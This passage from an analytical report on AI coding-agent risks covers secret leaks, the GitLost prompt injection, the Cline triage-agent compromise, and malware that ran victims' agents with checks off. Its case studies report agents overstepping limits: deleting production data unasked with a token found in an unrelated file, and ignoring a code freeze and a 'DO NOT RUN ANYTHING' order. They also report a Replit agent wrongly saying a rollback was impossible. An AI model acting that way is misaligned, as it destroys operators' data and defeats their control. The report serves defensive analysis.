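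The annual and monthly figures are inconsistent, because the annual rate of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, is higher than the highest month, which is impossible for a yearly average. The annual figures are supposed to count commits with a secret and the monthly figures to count secrets, but that makes the mismatch worse, since one commit can hold several secrets. The 1.5% baseline also looks like a count of secrets, because 28.65 million secrets divided by GitGuardian's 1.94 billion commits is 1.48%. GitGuardian probably left some commits or some kinds of secret out of the monthly series. Comparing Claude Code with the baseline within each set of figures is safer than combining the two sets.

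Much of the gap could come from the size of the commits. From April onwards, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as human ones. Suppose that every line is equally likely to contain a secret, whoever wrote it. If a typical commit leaks 1.5% of the time, one twice as long would leak about 3.0% of the time, close to the 3.2% that GitGuardian found. More generally,

relative leak rate per line = relative leak rate per commit ÷ relative commit size

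| Period | Leaks per commit, relative to the baseline | Lines per commit, relative to human commits | Leaks per line, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 as a whole | 2.1 | about 2 | about 1.1 |
| August peak | 2.4 | about 2 | about 1.2 |
| December, if sizes had evened out | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| December, if Claude Code's commits were still twice as long | about 1 | about 2 | about 0.5 |

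The table has two rows for December because GitGuardian writes both that commit sizes had evened out by the end of the year and that Claude Code's commits "remain consistently larger". If the sizes evened out, size alone could explain most of the rise and fall. If they didn't, agents were leaking fewer secrets per line than people by December.

The assumption behind this calculation is crude, because secrets tend to be in settings files and in code that connects to outside services, and thousands of lines of generated code may contain none. A few very large commits can also raise an average. Comparing commits of similar length and type would be a much better test. For an organisation counting its own leaks, the total matters more than the explanation. Twice as much code at the same rate per line still means twice as many leaked secrets, and reviewers have more lines to search.

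Who was using the agents may also have affected the rate. GitHub's population of active developers grew by a third in 2025, and beginners may be more likely to rely on an agent and to paste a key into their code. The rate peaked in August, and the cause of its later fall is also unclear. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but some of it may have come before then. The figures stop in December 2025, several generations of models ago, so they are a weak guide to how often a current agent leaks.

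### What co-author labels miss

GitGuardian identifies AI-assisted commits from their metadata, by looking for an agent's own GitHub account or a line crediting an AI tool as co-author. If a developer removes that line, the commit looks entirely human. Some terminal agents, including Google's Gemini CLI, work under the developer's identity and leave no detectable public trace, so Amplifying's *Remix Coding Agents*, an index of agents' public work, excludes them.

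The "human" baseline therefore includes an unknown amount of work by agents. If unlabelled agents leaked as often as Claude Code did in August, the true gap between agents and people was wider than the published one. Developers who leave the label on may also leak more or less often than those who remove it.

Even a correct label doesn't show who added the secret. The agent may have copied a key from a settings file into the code, or the developer may have pasted it in before the agent started working on the project. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the higher rate on the tool alone, since developers decide what to accept and publish.

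These figures also exclude leaks from finished products, where a key that appears in no public commit can still be readable by anyone who visits the website. "Vibe-coding" platforms let people build software by describing it to an AI. *LLM Coding Agents Are Munching Your Secrets* (Roleke, 2025) cites a RedHunt Labs finding that one in five websites built with these platforms exposed secrets, mostly keys for AI services.

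Figures for public repositories also leave out private ones, where secrets are more common. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. An agent that works on internal code will therefore often come across credentials, and anything that later exposes the code will expose them too.

### Commands saved with their passwords

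Stored approvals are another source of leaks. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves a rule in a settings file inside the project so it can run matching commands without asking. The rule may be a general pattern that covers any test command, or it may be the exact command. If the exact command contained a password, the password is saved in the file as plain text.

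Suppose a developer asks the agent to look something up in a test database, and the agent proposes a command that contains the database password. If the developer approves the command permanently to avoid another interruption, the approval saves a second copy of the password in a permissions file that the developer may never open. Christian (2026), in *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, describes finding 37 credentials stored this way while tidying up an unrelated setting.

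The file becomes public if the project does. The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for it and found 104,185 copies, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). About 1.1% of them, or 1,122 copies, contained at least one secret, and together these held 1,379 different secrets. Apiiro found a further 1,160 in older versions of the file, in settings files that teams share and in saved transcripts of agents' sessions, which brings the total to 2,539. (InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as a number of secrets, but that is the number of files.)

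Of the additional secrets, 734 were only in old versions, usually because somebody had deleted the file but left it in the project's history. Secrets also spread through copies of a project, which GitHub calls forks. Apiiro found 211 forks containing the same secrets as the originals.

More than a third of the 1,379 secrets gave direct access to a database. Others included 43 logins for public servers, 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and npm, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. The most serious included a database vendor's administrator-level cloud key and the owner's password for a database of medical records. Half of the affected repositories had been exposing a secret for at least 217 days.

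Apiiro did not test whether the secrets worked, so it is unknown how many of the 2,539 gave real access. One company confirmed that its key had been live. Apiiro counted a value only if it either matched a known key format or was a password or token next to the address of a public server, and only if an AI reviewer agreed. These rules would exclude many dummy values, but also some real secrets, such as a password for an internal server that an attacker could reach after getting into the network another way.

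The average is 1.1%, but the rate is much higher for heavy users than for light ones. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Apiiro's finding that roughly one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. The file grows each time somebody permanently approves another command, so an organisation whose developers use the agent all day should expect a rate closer to the higher figure.

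Claude Code tries to keep the file out of repositories by setting git to ignore it when the file is first created. This setting applies only on that computer, so it doesn't protect a colleague's copy of the project, and it has no effect if somebody has already committed the file. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file, which suggests that the agent often published it.

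A better model won't necessarily help, because the ordinary program around the model saves the approval. Apiiro reproduced the problem with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. It also examined 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code stored full commands in this way by default. In November 2026, Anthropic's head of Claude Code said the company was considering removing secrets from the saved file, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026).

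### The same file in published packages

Developers also publish the file by accident when they release software. npm builds a package from the contents of the project folder and includes Claude Code's settings unless the developer excludes them. Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* describes a program that monitored the npm registry and inspected about 46,500 new or updated packages. The program found the approvals file in 428 of them, and 33 of those files, in 30 packages, contained credentials. Lakera reports only that the files contained these credentials, though TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) calls them live.

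About one package in 1,550 exposed a credential, as did one approvals file in 13. The rate for approvals files is seven times what Apiiro found in repositories, and the difference is too large to be chance. However, the companies counted differently, because Lakera included test passwords for accounts on developers' own machines, which Apiiro's rules would mostly have excluded. People who publish packages may also be more likely to type tokens into commands, since publishing requires a token.

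Lakera found several tokens for publishing to npm. Anyone who copied one while it was valid could have released a tampered version of its owner's packages, so such a leak can harm everyone who installs them. Removing the file containing the token from the next version doesn't help much, because old versions of npm packages remain available and other people may have copies.

Automatic checks catch only some of these leaks. GitHub's push protection blocks commits that contain recognisable secrets, but database passwords have no standard format, and TechTalks quotes a researcher saying that these secrets are buried inside approved commands in a tool's settings. Exposed credentials are also a much wider problem than approved commands. Arghire (2026) reports in *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* that researchers found more than 500,000 working credentials in public GitHub repositories,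 about 200,000 of which appeared after GitHub turned on push protection by default. Even if all of Apiiro's 2,539 worked, they would be about half a percent of that total.

### MCP configuration files

MCP configuration files, which connect agents to outside tools, leak more secrets than stored approvals do. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in these files on public GitHub in 2025, MCP's first full year of use, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when tested. The secrets included keys for search services and design programs, and database addresses containing usernames and passwords.

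Poor instructions contribute to leaks. GitGuardian found that the official setup guides for popular MCP servers often show the key typed directly into the configuration file. Developers commit that file to give colleagues the same tools, and this can leak the key without the agent doing anything.

An organisation can also leave the key with a company that hosts MCP servers, but this concentrates the risk. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery, a popular registry and host, that exposed a token with excessive permissions. Anyone with the token could run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers. GitGuardian disclosed the flaw and does not describe anyone exploiting it.

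### What the model provider receives

The model behind a coding agent usually runs on the provider's servers, so the agent sends the files it reads and the output of its commands there for the model to process. If the agent lists all the environment variables to find one setting, it also sends the provider any access tokens they contain.

Encryption protects the text that a coding agent sends to its model provider while it is in transit. After it arrives, the people who could see it include provider staff with access to stored sessions and anyone who breaks into the provider's systems. Contracts and account settings determine how long the provider keeps the text and whether it may train models on it. A provider that the organisation has approved is entitled to receive its code, so sending it there is not a data leak. A leak can occur if the agent sends customer records that a contract forbids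 the organisation to share, or if a developer uses a personal subscription with weaker terms.

In November 2026, a coding assistant doing a routine code review could not find its configuration file, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions and leaked production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. Reading everything was a quick way to search for the one missing value. An agent seldom needs to see the value of a secret, because it can write code that refers to the secret by name, and the computer fills in the value when the code runs.

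A provider can also receive data that the model never reads. The security vendor Penligent describes a researcher's test of xAI's coding agent Grok Build (version 0.2.93). In the test, the program uploaded the complete git repository, regardless of which files the task required, and the researcher could reconstruct the repository from the captured upload. A git repository contains the project's history, so such an upload can include passwords that somebody deleted from the code years ago.

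When the researcher retested the same version after the findings became public, the server sent a setting that switched off the uploads. Penligent points out that this doesn't guarantee that the change reached every user or that the company deleted the data it already had. The test covered one product in one configuration, so other agents may not do the same, but it shows that an organisation can't tell what leaves its network from which files an agent appears to open. An organisation can check this directly by recording the agent's network traffic in a test project with fake secrets. Roleke set up a similar test, logging the secrets that agents sent to model providers.

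Leaked credentials are easier to recover from than leaked code or personal data. An organisation can revoke a token that it should not have sent, which makes the provider's copy useless. If it sent source code or a customer's medical history, it must rely on the provider to delete the copy.

### Malware that used its victims' agents

Attackers can also use a victim's own coding agents to find data to steal. On 26 August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, in an attack known as s1ngularity. When a computer installed one of these versions, a script looked for the coding agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It ran any it found with permission checks turned off and told them to list files that might hold secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. The script then uploaded its findings to a public repository in the victim's GitHub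 account.

Approvals gave no protection, because the malware started the agents itself and chose their settings. But the agents were a small part of the theft. The script's ordinary code collected GitHub tokens, npm tokens and environment variables whether or not the computer had an agent on it. The agents could add to what was stolen only if at least one of the three was installed and logged in, its model complied (some refused), and the resulting list included a file with a working secret that the script had not already taken.

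Three months later, Shai-Hulud 2 stole tens of thousands of secrets using conventional searches instead. If such malware can already run under the developer's account, having an agent installed probably adds little to what the malware can steal. An agent might still find secrets that a conventional search misses, such as a password described in a note but not labelled.

The files that agents leave behind may help thieves more than the agents themselves do. Saved approvals, session transcripts and MCP configuration files put more copies of secrets on the disk, where malware can find them without running the agent. Future malware could easily search agents' memory folders too. Stolen tokens often stay useful for a long time. GitGuardian found that over 64% of the valid secrets it detected in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

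### GitLost

An attacker can steal data without running anything on the victim's computer if an agent will fetch it on request. In 2026, the security firm Noma Labs showed that a politely worded issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or request) could get GitHub's own AI agent to read a private repository and post its contents publicly. Noma Labs named the flaw GitLost, as The Next Web's *GitLost* reported.

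This is a prompt injection, and it depended on three conditions:

1. The agent read text that a stranger could write. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue in a public repository.
2. The agent had a credential that opened a private repository.
3. The agent could post its output where the stranger could read it.

Each of these conditions is common and useful. A project may want an agent to answer bug reports from the public, which requires the first and third. It may also want the agent to consult private code to improve its answers, which adds the second. The person who sets up the agent may introduce the conditions at different times, and none looks dangerous on its own.

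GitLost, a demonstration by researchers, shows that the agent could leak private code under these conditions. It does not show how many organisations had an agent set up this way or whether anyone has stolen data from them. In July 2026 The Next Web reported that the flaw had no fix in code and that GitHub had not yet documented it. The lack of a code fix is to be expected with a prompt injection.

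An organisation can still prevent this theft by removing one of the conditions. Access to private code is often the easiest to remove, because an agent in a public repository that has only GitHub's standard job token can't read a private one unless somebody gives it a broader token. If the agent does need private code, the organisation can keep it from answering strangers, or have a person read each reply before it appears.

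Removing the first condition alone would not have prevented the PixelLeak cases. Those agents also had access to private material and a way to publish it, and a colleague's request for screenshots was enough to trigger the leaks.

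## Destructive commands

Unlike a leak, a destructive command deletes or overwrites an organisation's original data, so work may stop until somebody finds another copy. Most such commands are ordinary. Developers delete test databases, old copies and unused servers every week, and an agent that couldn't delete anything couldn't clean up after itself. None of the main cases from 2025 and 2026 involved an attacker, and in most of them an agent deleted something as a step in a routine job.

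### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms and similar businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, a code editor with an agent built in, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. It largely agrees with the account that Abdelwahab wrote for the hosting company, Railway, and together they give this sequence:

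1. The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, in which the login details it had did not match the ones the system expected.
3. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is Railway's term for a unit of storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
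4. It looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where customers reach a service.
5. The token had account-wide scope, so it also permitted deleting any volume in the account.
6. The agent sent Railway one request to delete a volume. The identifier in the request belonged to the production volume.
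7. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. Crane says that it took nine seconds.

Railway already delayed deletions made on its dashboard, the web page where customers manage their projects, so a person who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used Railway's API, the interface for programs, where the same deletion was immediate and final. Railway changed this after the incident.

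Neither account explains how the production volume's identifier ended up in a request meant for staging. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, the case combines overreach in steps 3 and 4 with a mistaken belief in step 6. If the belief had been correct, the agent would have overreached just as far, but PocketOS would have lost some test data and the public would never have heard about it.

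### Were the backups gone?

Crane wrote that the deletion also destroyed the backups. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Crane objected that a copy kept in the same place as the original hardly counts as a backup. PocketOS resumed service using the newest copy it could restore, which was three months old, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything more.

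Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS got all its data back. The agent's request had set off a cascading delete, which removes a record along with everything listed under it, and this made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Abdelwahab explains that customers can schedule their own backups, and that Railway also stores "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has scheduled any. Abdelwahab does not specify which kind Railway used to recover the data.

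Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) quotes a 27 April message in which Crane confirmed that Railway had "recovered the data (thank God!)". Crane had been publicly criticizing Railway and had contacted lawyers, so this confirmation is much better evidence than Railway's word alone.

Early reports that the data was permanently lost were therefore wrong, though they matched what Crane could see at the time. The site's first story, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, had described months of data as wiped out. The error has lasted longer in reference material such as the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor that records the deletion of all backups and "significant data loss".

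The OECD entry also lists a 30-hour outage, which probably comes from Crane's "30-hour timeline". That timeline ran from the deletion to Crane's post, and by then customers were working again with old data. The full data took up to three days to restore. Anyone using PocketOS to estimate the damage from such an accident should count up to three days of disrupted service and a great deal of manual work, but no permanent loss.

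PocketOS was still lucky, because it could not restore the surviving copy itself and did not know for more than a day whether one existed.

The accounts also differ on tokens. Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", with unlimited powers, while Abdelwahab points out that narrower tokens existed. Both are partly right. A token for the staging environment alone could not have touched production, but the holder of a narrower Railway token can still do anything within the area it covers. Crane's token was for managing web addresses, presumably those of the live service. The narrowest token for that job would probably have covered production too, and so allowed the same deletion.

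### A restored file that made a command dangerous

Two months before the PocketOS incident, Claude Code deleted the production setup of DataTalks.Club, a site offering free courses in data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, gave a first-hand account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* and a fuller one in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

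Grigorev managed his servers on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, with a program called Terraform. Terraform creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a "state file". Its destroy command deletes everything on that list, so whether the command is safe depends on what the state file contains when somebody runs it.

On 26 February 2026, Grigorev wanted to add a second website. Claude advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he chose to share the existing setup, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed laptops and left Terraform's state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing servers and planned to create about a hundred resources instead of the five or six he expected. Claude Code was running with its permission checks off, so it started creating them before he had taken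 in the number.

He stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. According to the interview, he told it not to touch production, to delete only the new resources, and to show him a list first. While it worked, he copied an archive of the old Terraform folder to the new laptop so the agent could compare the two. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, and Grigorev didn't notice that this replaced the list of duplicates with the list of real production resources.

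Some duplicates were awkward to delete one at a time, so the agent proposed using the destroy command instead. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead. The command would have removed only the duplicates if it had run before the agent unpacked the archive, but now it deleted the database, the network and the servers behind the platform, which held two and a half years of students' coursework.

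Fortune (2026) attributed the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also depended on the correct file arriving at the wrong moment. Recovering a missing file usually makes a system safer, so neither the agent nor its user had an obvious reason to stop and check.

Grigorev stayed calm at first because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. Then he found that deleting the database had also deleted its automatic backups. He upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and support staff found a copy that customers couldn't see. They restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, about 24 hours after the deletion.

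### Forty-eight thousand files in 103 seconds

No hosting company keeps a backup of the files on a local computer. In September 2026, a developer posted on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. The developer later deleted the post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The most detailed surviving description is a Russian report, Antipov's (2026) *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("'I broke something'. Claude confessed after deleting 48,000 files").

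The project analysed historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The agent had one task left, to refresh a mirror (a second copy) of the project for testing. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. For example, a junction called "data" in the copy might lead to the live project's data folder. Deleting the junction would remove only the link, but opening it and deleting what is inside would remove the live files. The agent's script deleted the files inside all 614 junctions and left the junctions themselves in place.

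The script logged 55,550 deletions. The developer attributed 7,332 of them to the old mirror, which leaves 48,218 live files, or 87% of the total. The deletions also damaged the hidden folder where git keeps a project's history, which is the usual means of recovering earlier versions. The developer admitted having no current copy on a remote server. Nobody has independently confirmed the losses.

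The script deleted more than 500 files a second and finished before the agent warned the developer. A person approving each command would have seen a request to delete an old test copy, which the task required. To spot the danger, they would have had to read the script and know that the mirror contained junctions.

Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a component for running Linux programs. A sandbox that allowed changes only to the mirror should have blocked the deletions. But if the developer had started the session in the live project, a sandbox might not have protected its files, because sandboxed commands can write to the working folder.

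Tom's Hardware reported two similar accidents in August. In *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it. In *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Anthropic's safety system had switched the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion. Opus 5 is much newer than the model at PocketOS, so at least one round of improvement has not fixed the problem.

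### Amazon and Kiro

The Amazon case is different because the agent may have deleted exactly what it planned to delete. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported in February 2026 that AWS had suffered a 13-hour interruption to one system in mid-December, after engineers let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon both sells and uses, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon gave such tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not obtained a second person's approval, which such a change normally needs.

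Amazon rejected the newspaper's explanation. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. The region was one of two in mainland China, according to a statement to Reuters reported by The Decoder. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

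The two versions conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon called the presence of AI tools a coincidence but its published reply does not deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The deletion required both excess permissions and a drastic choice of repair. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and gave no figures. Its main remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, would catch a bad decision by a person or an agent.

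A second event remains in dispute. Employees told the Financial Times that an earlier outage had involved another of the company's tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon at first said that both incidents were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later publicly called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the event happened elsewhere in Amazon, but outsiders cannot check this.

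In March, Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) described a briefing note from Amazon's retail business. The note identified a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. This is some evidence against coincidence, though the note also listed other factors and concerns a different part of the company.

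### Would a written instruction have been enough?

Telling an agent not to delete anything does not always stop it, as the best-known early case shows. In July 2025, Replit's agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies while the investor Jason Lemkin was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent told him that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier version, but he got the data back anyway.

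The models of July 2025 are long obsolete, so the Replit incident is weak evidence of how often a current agent would ignore a code freeze. It is still enough to show that an instruction doesn't guarantee safety, and there have been other failures. Crane cites an incident from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. Someone on Cursor's team attributed that to a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to enforce such limits.

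The PocketOS case is a less clear test of safety rules than Crane suggests. Crane says the agent broke every explicit safety rule it had, but the quoted rule about destruction prohibited only "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user hadn't asked for, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. A careful reader would have seen that the same concern applied. Still, the case shows a general rule failing in a situation it didn't explicitly cover. A rule against deleting Railway volumes would have been a fairer test, but Crane would have had to foresee an agent deleting a volume with a token intended for web addresses, and PocketOS didn't know the token could do that.

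An obedient agent can still break a rule if it is wrong about the facts. "Never delete production data" would not have stopped an agent that mistook production for staging. Grigorev gave very nearly that instruction, and the agent could have treated the deletion as allowed because its task was to delete duplicates. A ban on all deletion would have prevented the accident, but also the clean-up he had asked for. It would have had the same effect in the case of the 48,000 files, where removing the old mirror was part of the job.

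Grigorev had asked to see a list before anything was deleted. That instruction might have worked if the agent had applied it again before running the destroy command. A fresh list would have included the production database, and he knew his system well enough to recognise it. An instruction to show the exact targets immediately before a deletion gives a person a chance to catch a false belief about what will be deleted. It still relies on the agent to comply and on the person to read the list, which might be thousands of lines long.

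Instructions probably prevent some deletions, but the public cases don't reveal how often, because it isn't news when an agent follows an instruction to leave a database alone. Those cases do show that an instruction isn't sufficient by itself, and that a more obedient model would fix only part of the problem.

### The cases side by side

The agents' beliefs in this table are inferences from what they did or wrote, and are less certain than the rest.

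| Case | What the agent was asked to do | What it seems to have believed | What permission made it possible | What was lost | What was recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Help build software, under a freeze on changes | Unclear; it later described panicking at empty query results | Write access to the live database | Records on over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | The data |
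| Amazon, December 2025 | Make changes to resolve an issue | Deleting and recreating the environment was the best fix | An engineer's role with more access than expected | 13 hours of one service in one region, by the Financial Times' account | The service; no reports of lost data |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Remove duplicate resources | The state file listed only duplicates | Cloud access covering production, with permission checks off | Servers, database and visible backups | The database, after about 24 hours |
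| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine task in staging | The volume belonged to staging | An account-wide token found on disk | Production database; backups seemed lost | All the data, within three days |
| Windows project, September 2026 | Refresh a test copy | Everything inside the old copy was disposable | The user account's power to delete files | 48,218 live files and local git history, by the developer's account | No recovery reported |

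In all five cases, the agent could delete live data or a live system from where it was working, but in at least three, the job didn't require that access. The PocketOS task concerned staging, Grigorev wanted duplicates removed, and the Windows developer wanted a fresh test copy. Separating test work from production would have prevented each of these three accidents or made it much smaller.

In the same three cases, the agent's target had a misleading label. PocketOS's volume identifier evidently didn't show the agent that the volume was in production. Terraform's destroy command looks the same whether the list contains three test servers or a company's entire infrastructure, and a junction looks like a folder. Having a person approve the command gives little protection here, because that person sees the same label as the agent. Amazon's case is probably different. If Kiro correctly identified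 the environment as live before deleting it, better labels would not have helped, but a second engineer might have.

Most of the agents were also trying to repair or tidy something. Deleting a broken thing and making a new one is often the quickest repair in software. Kiro's reported plan to delete and recreate an environment follows this reasoning, as does the plan to delete the old mirror before building another. The approach works well for a test server that a script can rebuild in minutes, but a new database has none of the old one's contents. The risk may therefore be highest during clean-up jobs, which a supervisor is likely to regard as harmless.

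In these three incidents, whatever could delete the data could also delete, or at least hide, the backups. At DataTalks.Club the automatic backups disappeared with the database, at PocketOS they appeared to, and on the Windows computer the project's history was inside the folder that the script was emptying. Both companies recovered, and each had a provider with a copy that the company's own credentials could not reach. The Windows developer had no such provider and, as far as anyone has reported, recovered nothing. Developers can check whether the credential that can delete their data can also delete its backups.

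### Why these cases can't give a rate

A rate needs two numbers, how many times agents caused serious deletions and how many times they had the chance. Neither is available.

The number of known deletions depends partly on who is willing to report them. Crane and Grigorev published their own mistakes. Amazon had an internal report on its outage, but the public learned of it only because employees spoke to a newspaper. Companies with lawyers and press offices probably have more such incidents than are publicly known. Many individuals report theirs only in product forums. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user describes asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder and losing 700 GB from across the drive. *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, a thread on Cursor's forum, describes a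 similar accident.

Some reports are also wrong about the cause. One developer blamed Claude Code for repeatedly discarding unsaved changes to a project, then discovered that the cause was the developer's own tool running in the background. Other reports repeat an event that has already been reported. SC Media UK's article on the 48,000 files relies on TechRadar's, which relies on the deleted Reddit post, so all three accounts come from one unconfirmed source. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, bases its Kiro entry on press articles and Amazon's reply. Such a database helps researchers find cases, but it can't account for those that nobody reported.

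The number of opportunities is larger and even less certain. Anthropic's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September. At the September pace, Anthropic alone would have a serious deletion about every 33 days if one change in a million caused one, and about every nine years if one in 100 million did. Five public cases from the whole industry can't show which rate is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how many changes the industry merges or what share of accidents becomes public. Merged changes are also a poor measure of opportunities, because an agent may run hundreds of commands without producing a merged change, and most of those commands couldn't delete anything important.

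The same gap makes it hard to learn from the conditions the accidents share. All five agents apparently acted without a second person checking the deletion. If 95% of uneventful sessions also run that way, the pattern doesn't show whether such a check reduces the risk. The details of each case, such as whether a reviewer would have recognised the PocketOS volume as production, provide a better argument for a check. They can show that a precaution would have stopped a particular accident, but not how many accidents it would prevent in a year.

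Growth makes trends just as hard to read. Anthropic's merges rose twelvefold in four months. If accidental deletions there had doubled over the same period, the risk per merge would have fallen to a sixth of its earlier level, even though staff would have heard of twice as many accidents.

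## Harm passed on to customers and outsiders

When an agent deletes a company's database, customers lose a service they use. An agent that can publish software can hurt them more directly, by putting harmful code on their computers.

A release credential lets its holder publish a new version of a program under the publisher's name. Suppose the dentists' software firm also makes a small program for reception computers, which 400 practices have installed and which updates itself every night. Anyone who holds the firm's release token can publish a new version, and by morning the computers at all 400 practices will have fetched it and run it with the receptionist's access, even though the token gives no direct access to those computers. A malicious version would pass both the distribution service's check that the token is genuine and the computers' check that the update came from the firm. The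 firm's inventory lists the token and its "publish" permission, but not the 400 practices that the token can affect.

The harm can spread further when customers are developers, because their computers often hold release credentials too. Self-spreading malware such as Shai-Hulud 2 depends on such credentials.

### The Cline release

Cline makes an open-source coding agent. According to its *Post-mortem* (2026), on 21 December 2025 the company set up a separate agent, running on Claude, to sort the issues that the public opened in its GitHub repository. This agent could run commands on its host machine while handling the issues. Cline now calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

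The sorting job could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change any code. However, Cline had not fully separated it from the job that published nightly versions, so it was possible to get from the sorting job to the publishing job and the release credentials. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, found this weakness and reported it on 1 January 2026.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm. They used a release token that was still active because Cline had responded late to Khan's report and then revoked the wrong token. The unauthorised version added only a step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Its main program file was identical to the previous version's, so it would have worked as usual for a developer trying it out. Cline published a clean version about eight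 hours later.

The tampered version was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to a grith.ai blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The number of developer machines compromised was probably lower than the headline's 4,000, because CI runners and security scanners also download npm packages, and one machine can download the same package several times.

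Cline says that OpenClaw posed no security risk and that nobody accessed user data. The blog more alarmingly describes an agent "with full system access" installed without consent. An LWN reader pointed out that OpenClaw does nothing until somebody gives it a key for a language model, so for most users the damage was probably an unwanted program to remove. The damage was limited because whoever published the version chose to install OpenClaw, when the same added step could have installed a program that steals passwords.

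How that person got the token is less certain. The blog states as fact that the attacker planted instructions in an issue's title. Cline describes only what an attacker could have done, though it adds that Khan found signs of compromise in the nightly job. The path Khan reported is the most likely explanation. Cline checked its other releases from the 58 days between setting up the sorting agent and the incident, and found none that were unauthorised.

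### Destructive instructions in Amazon Q

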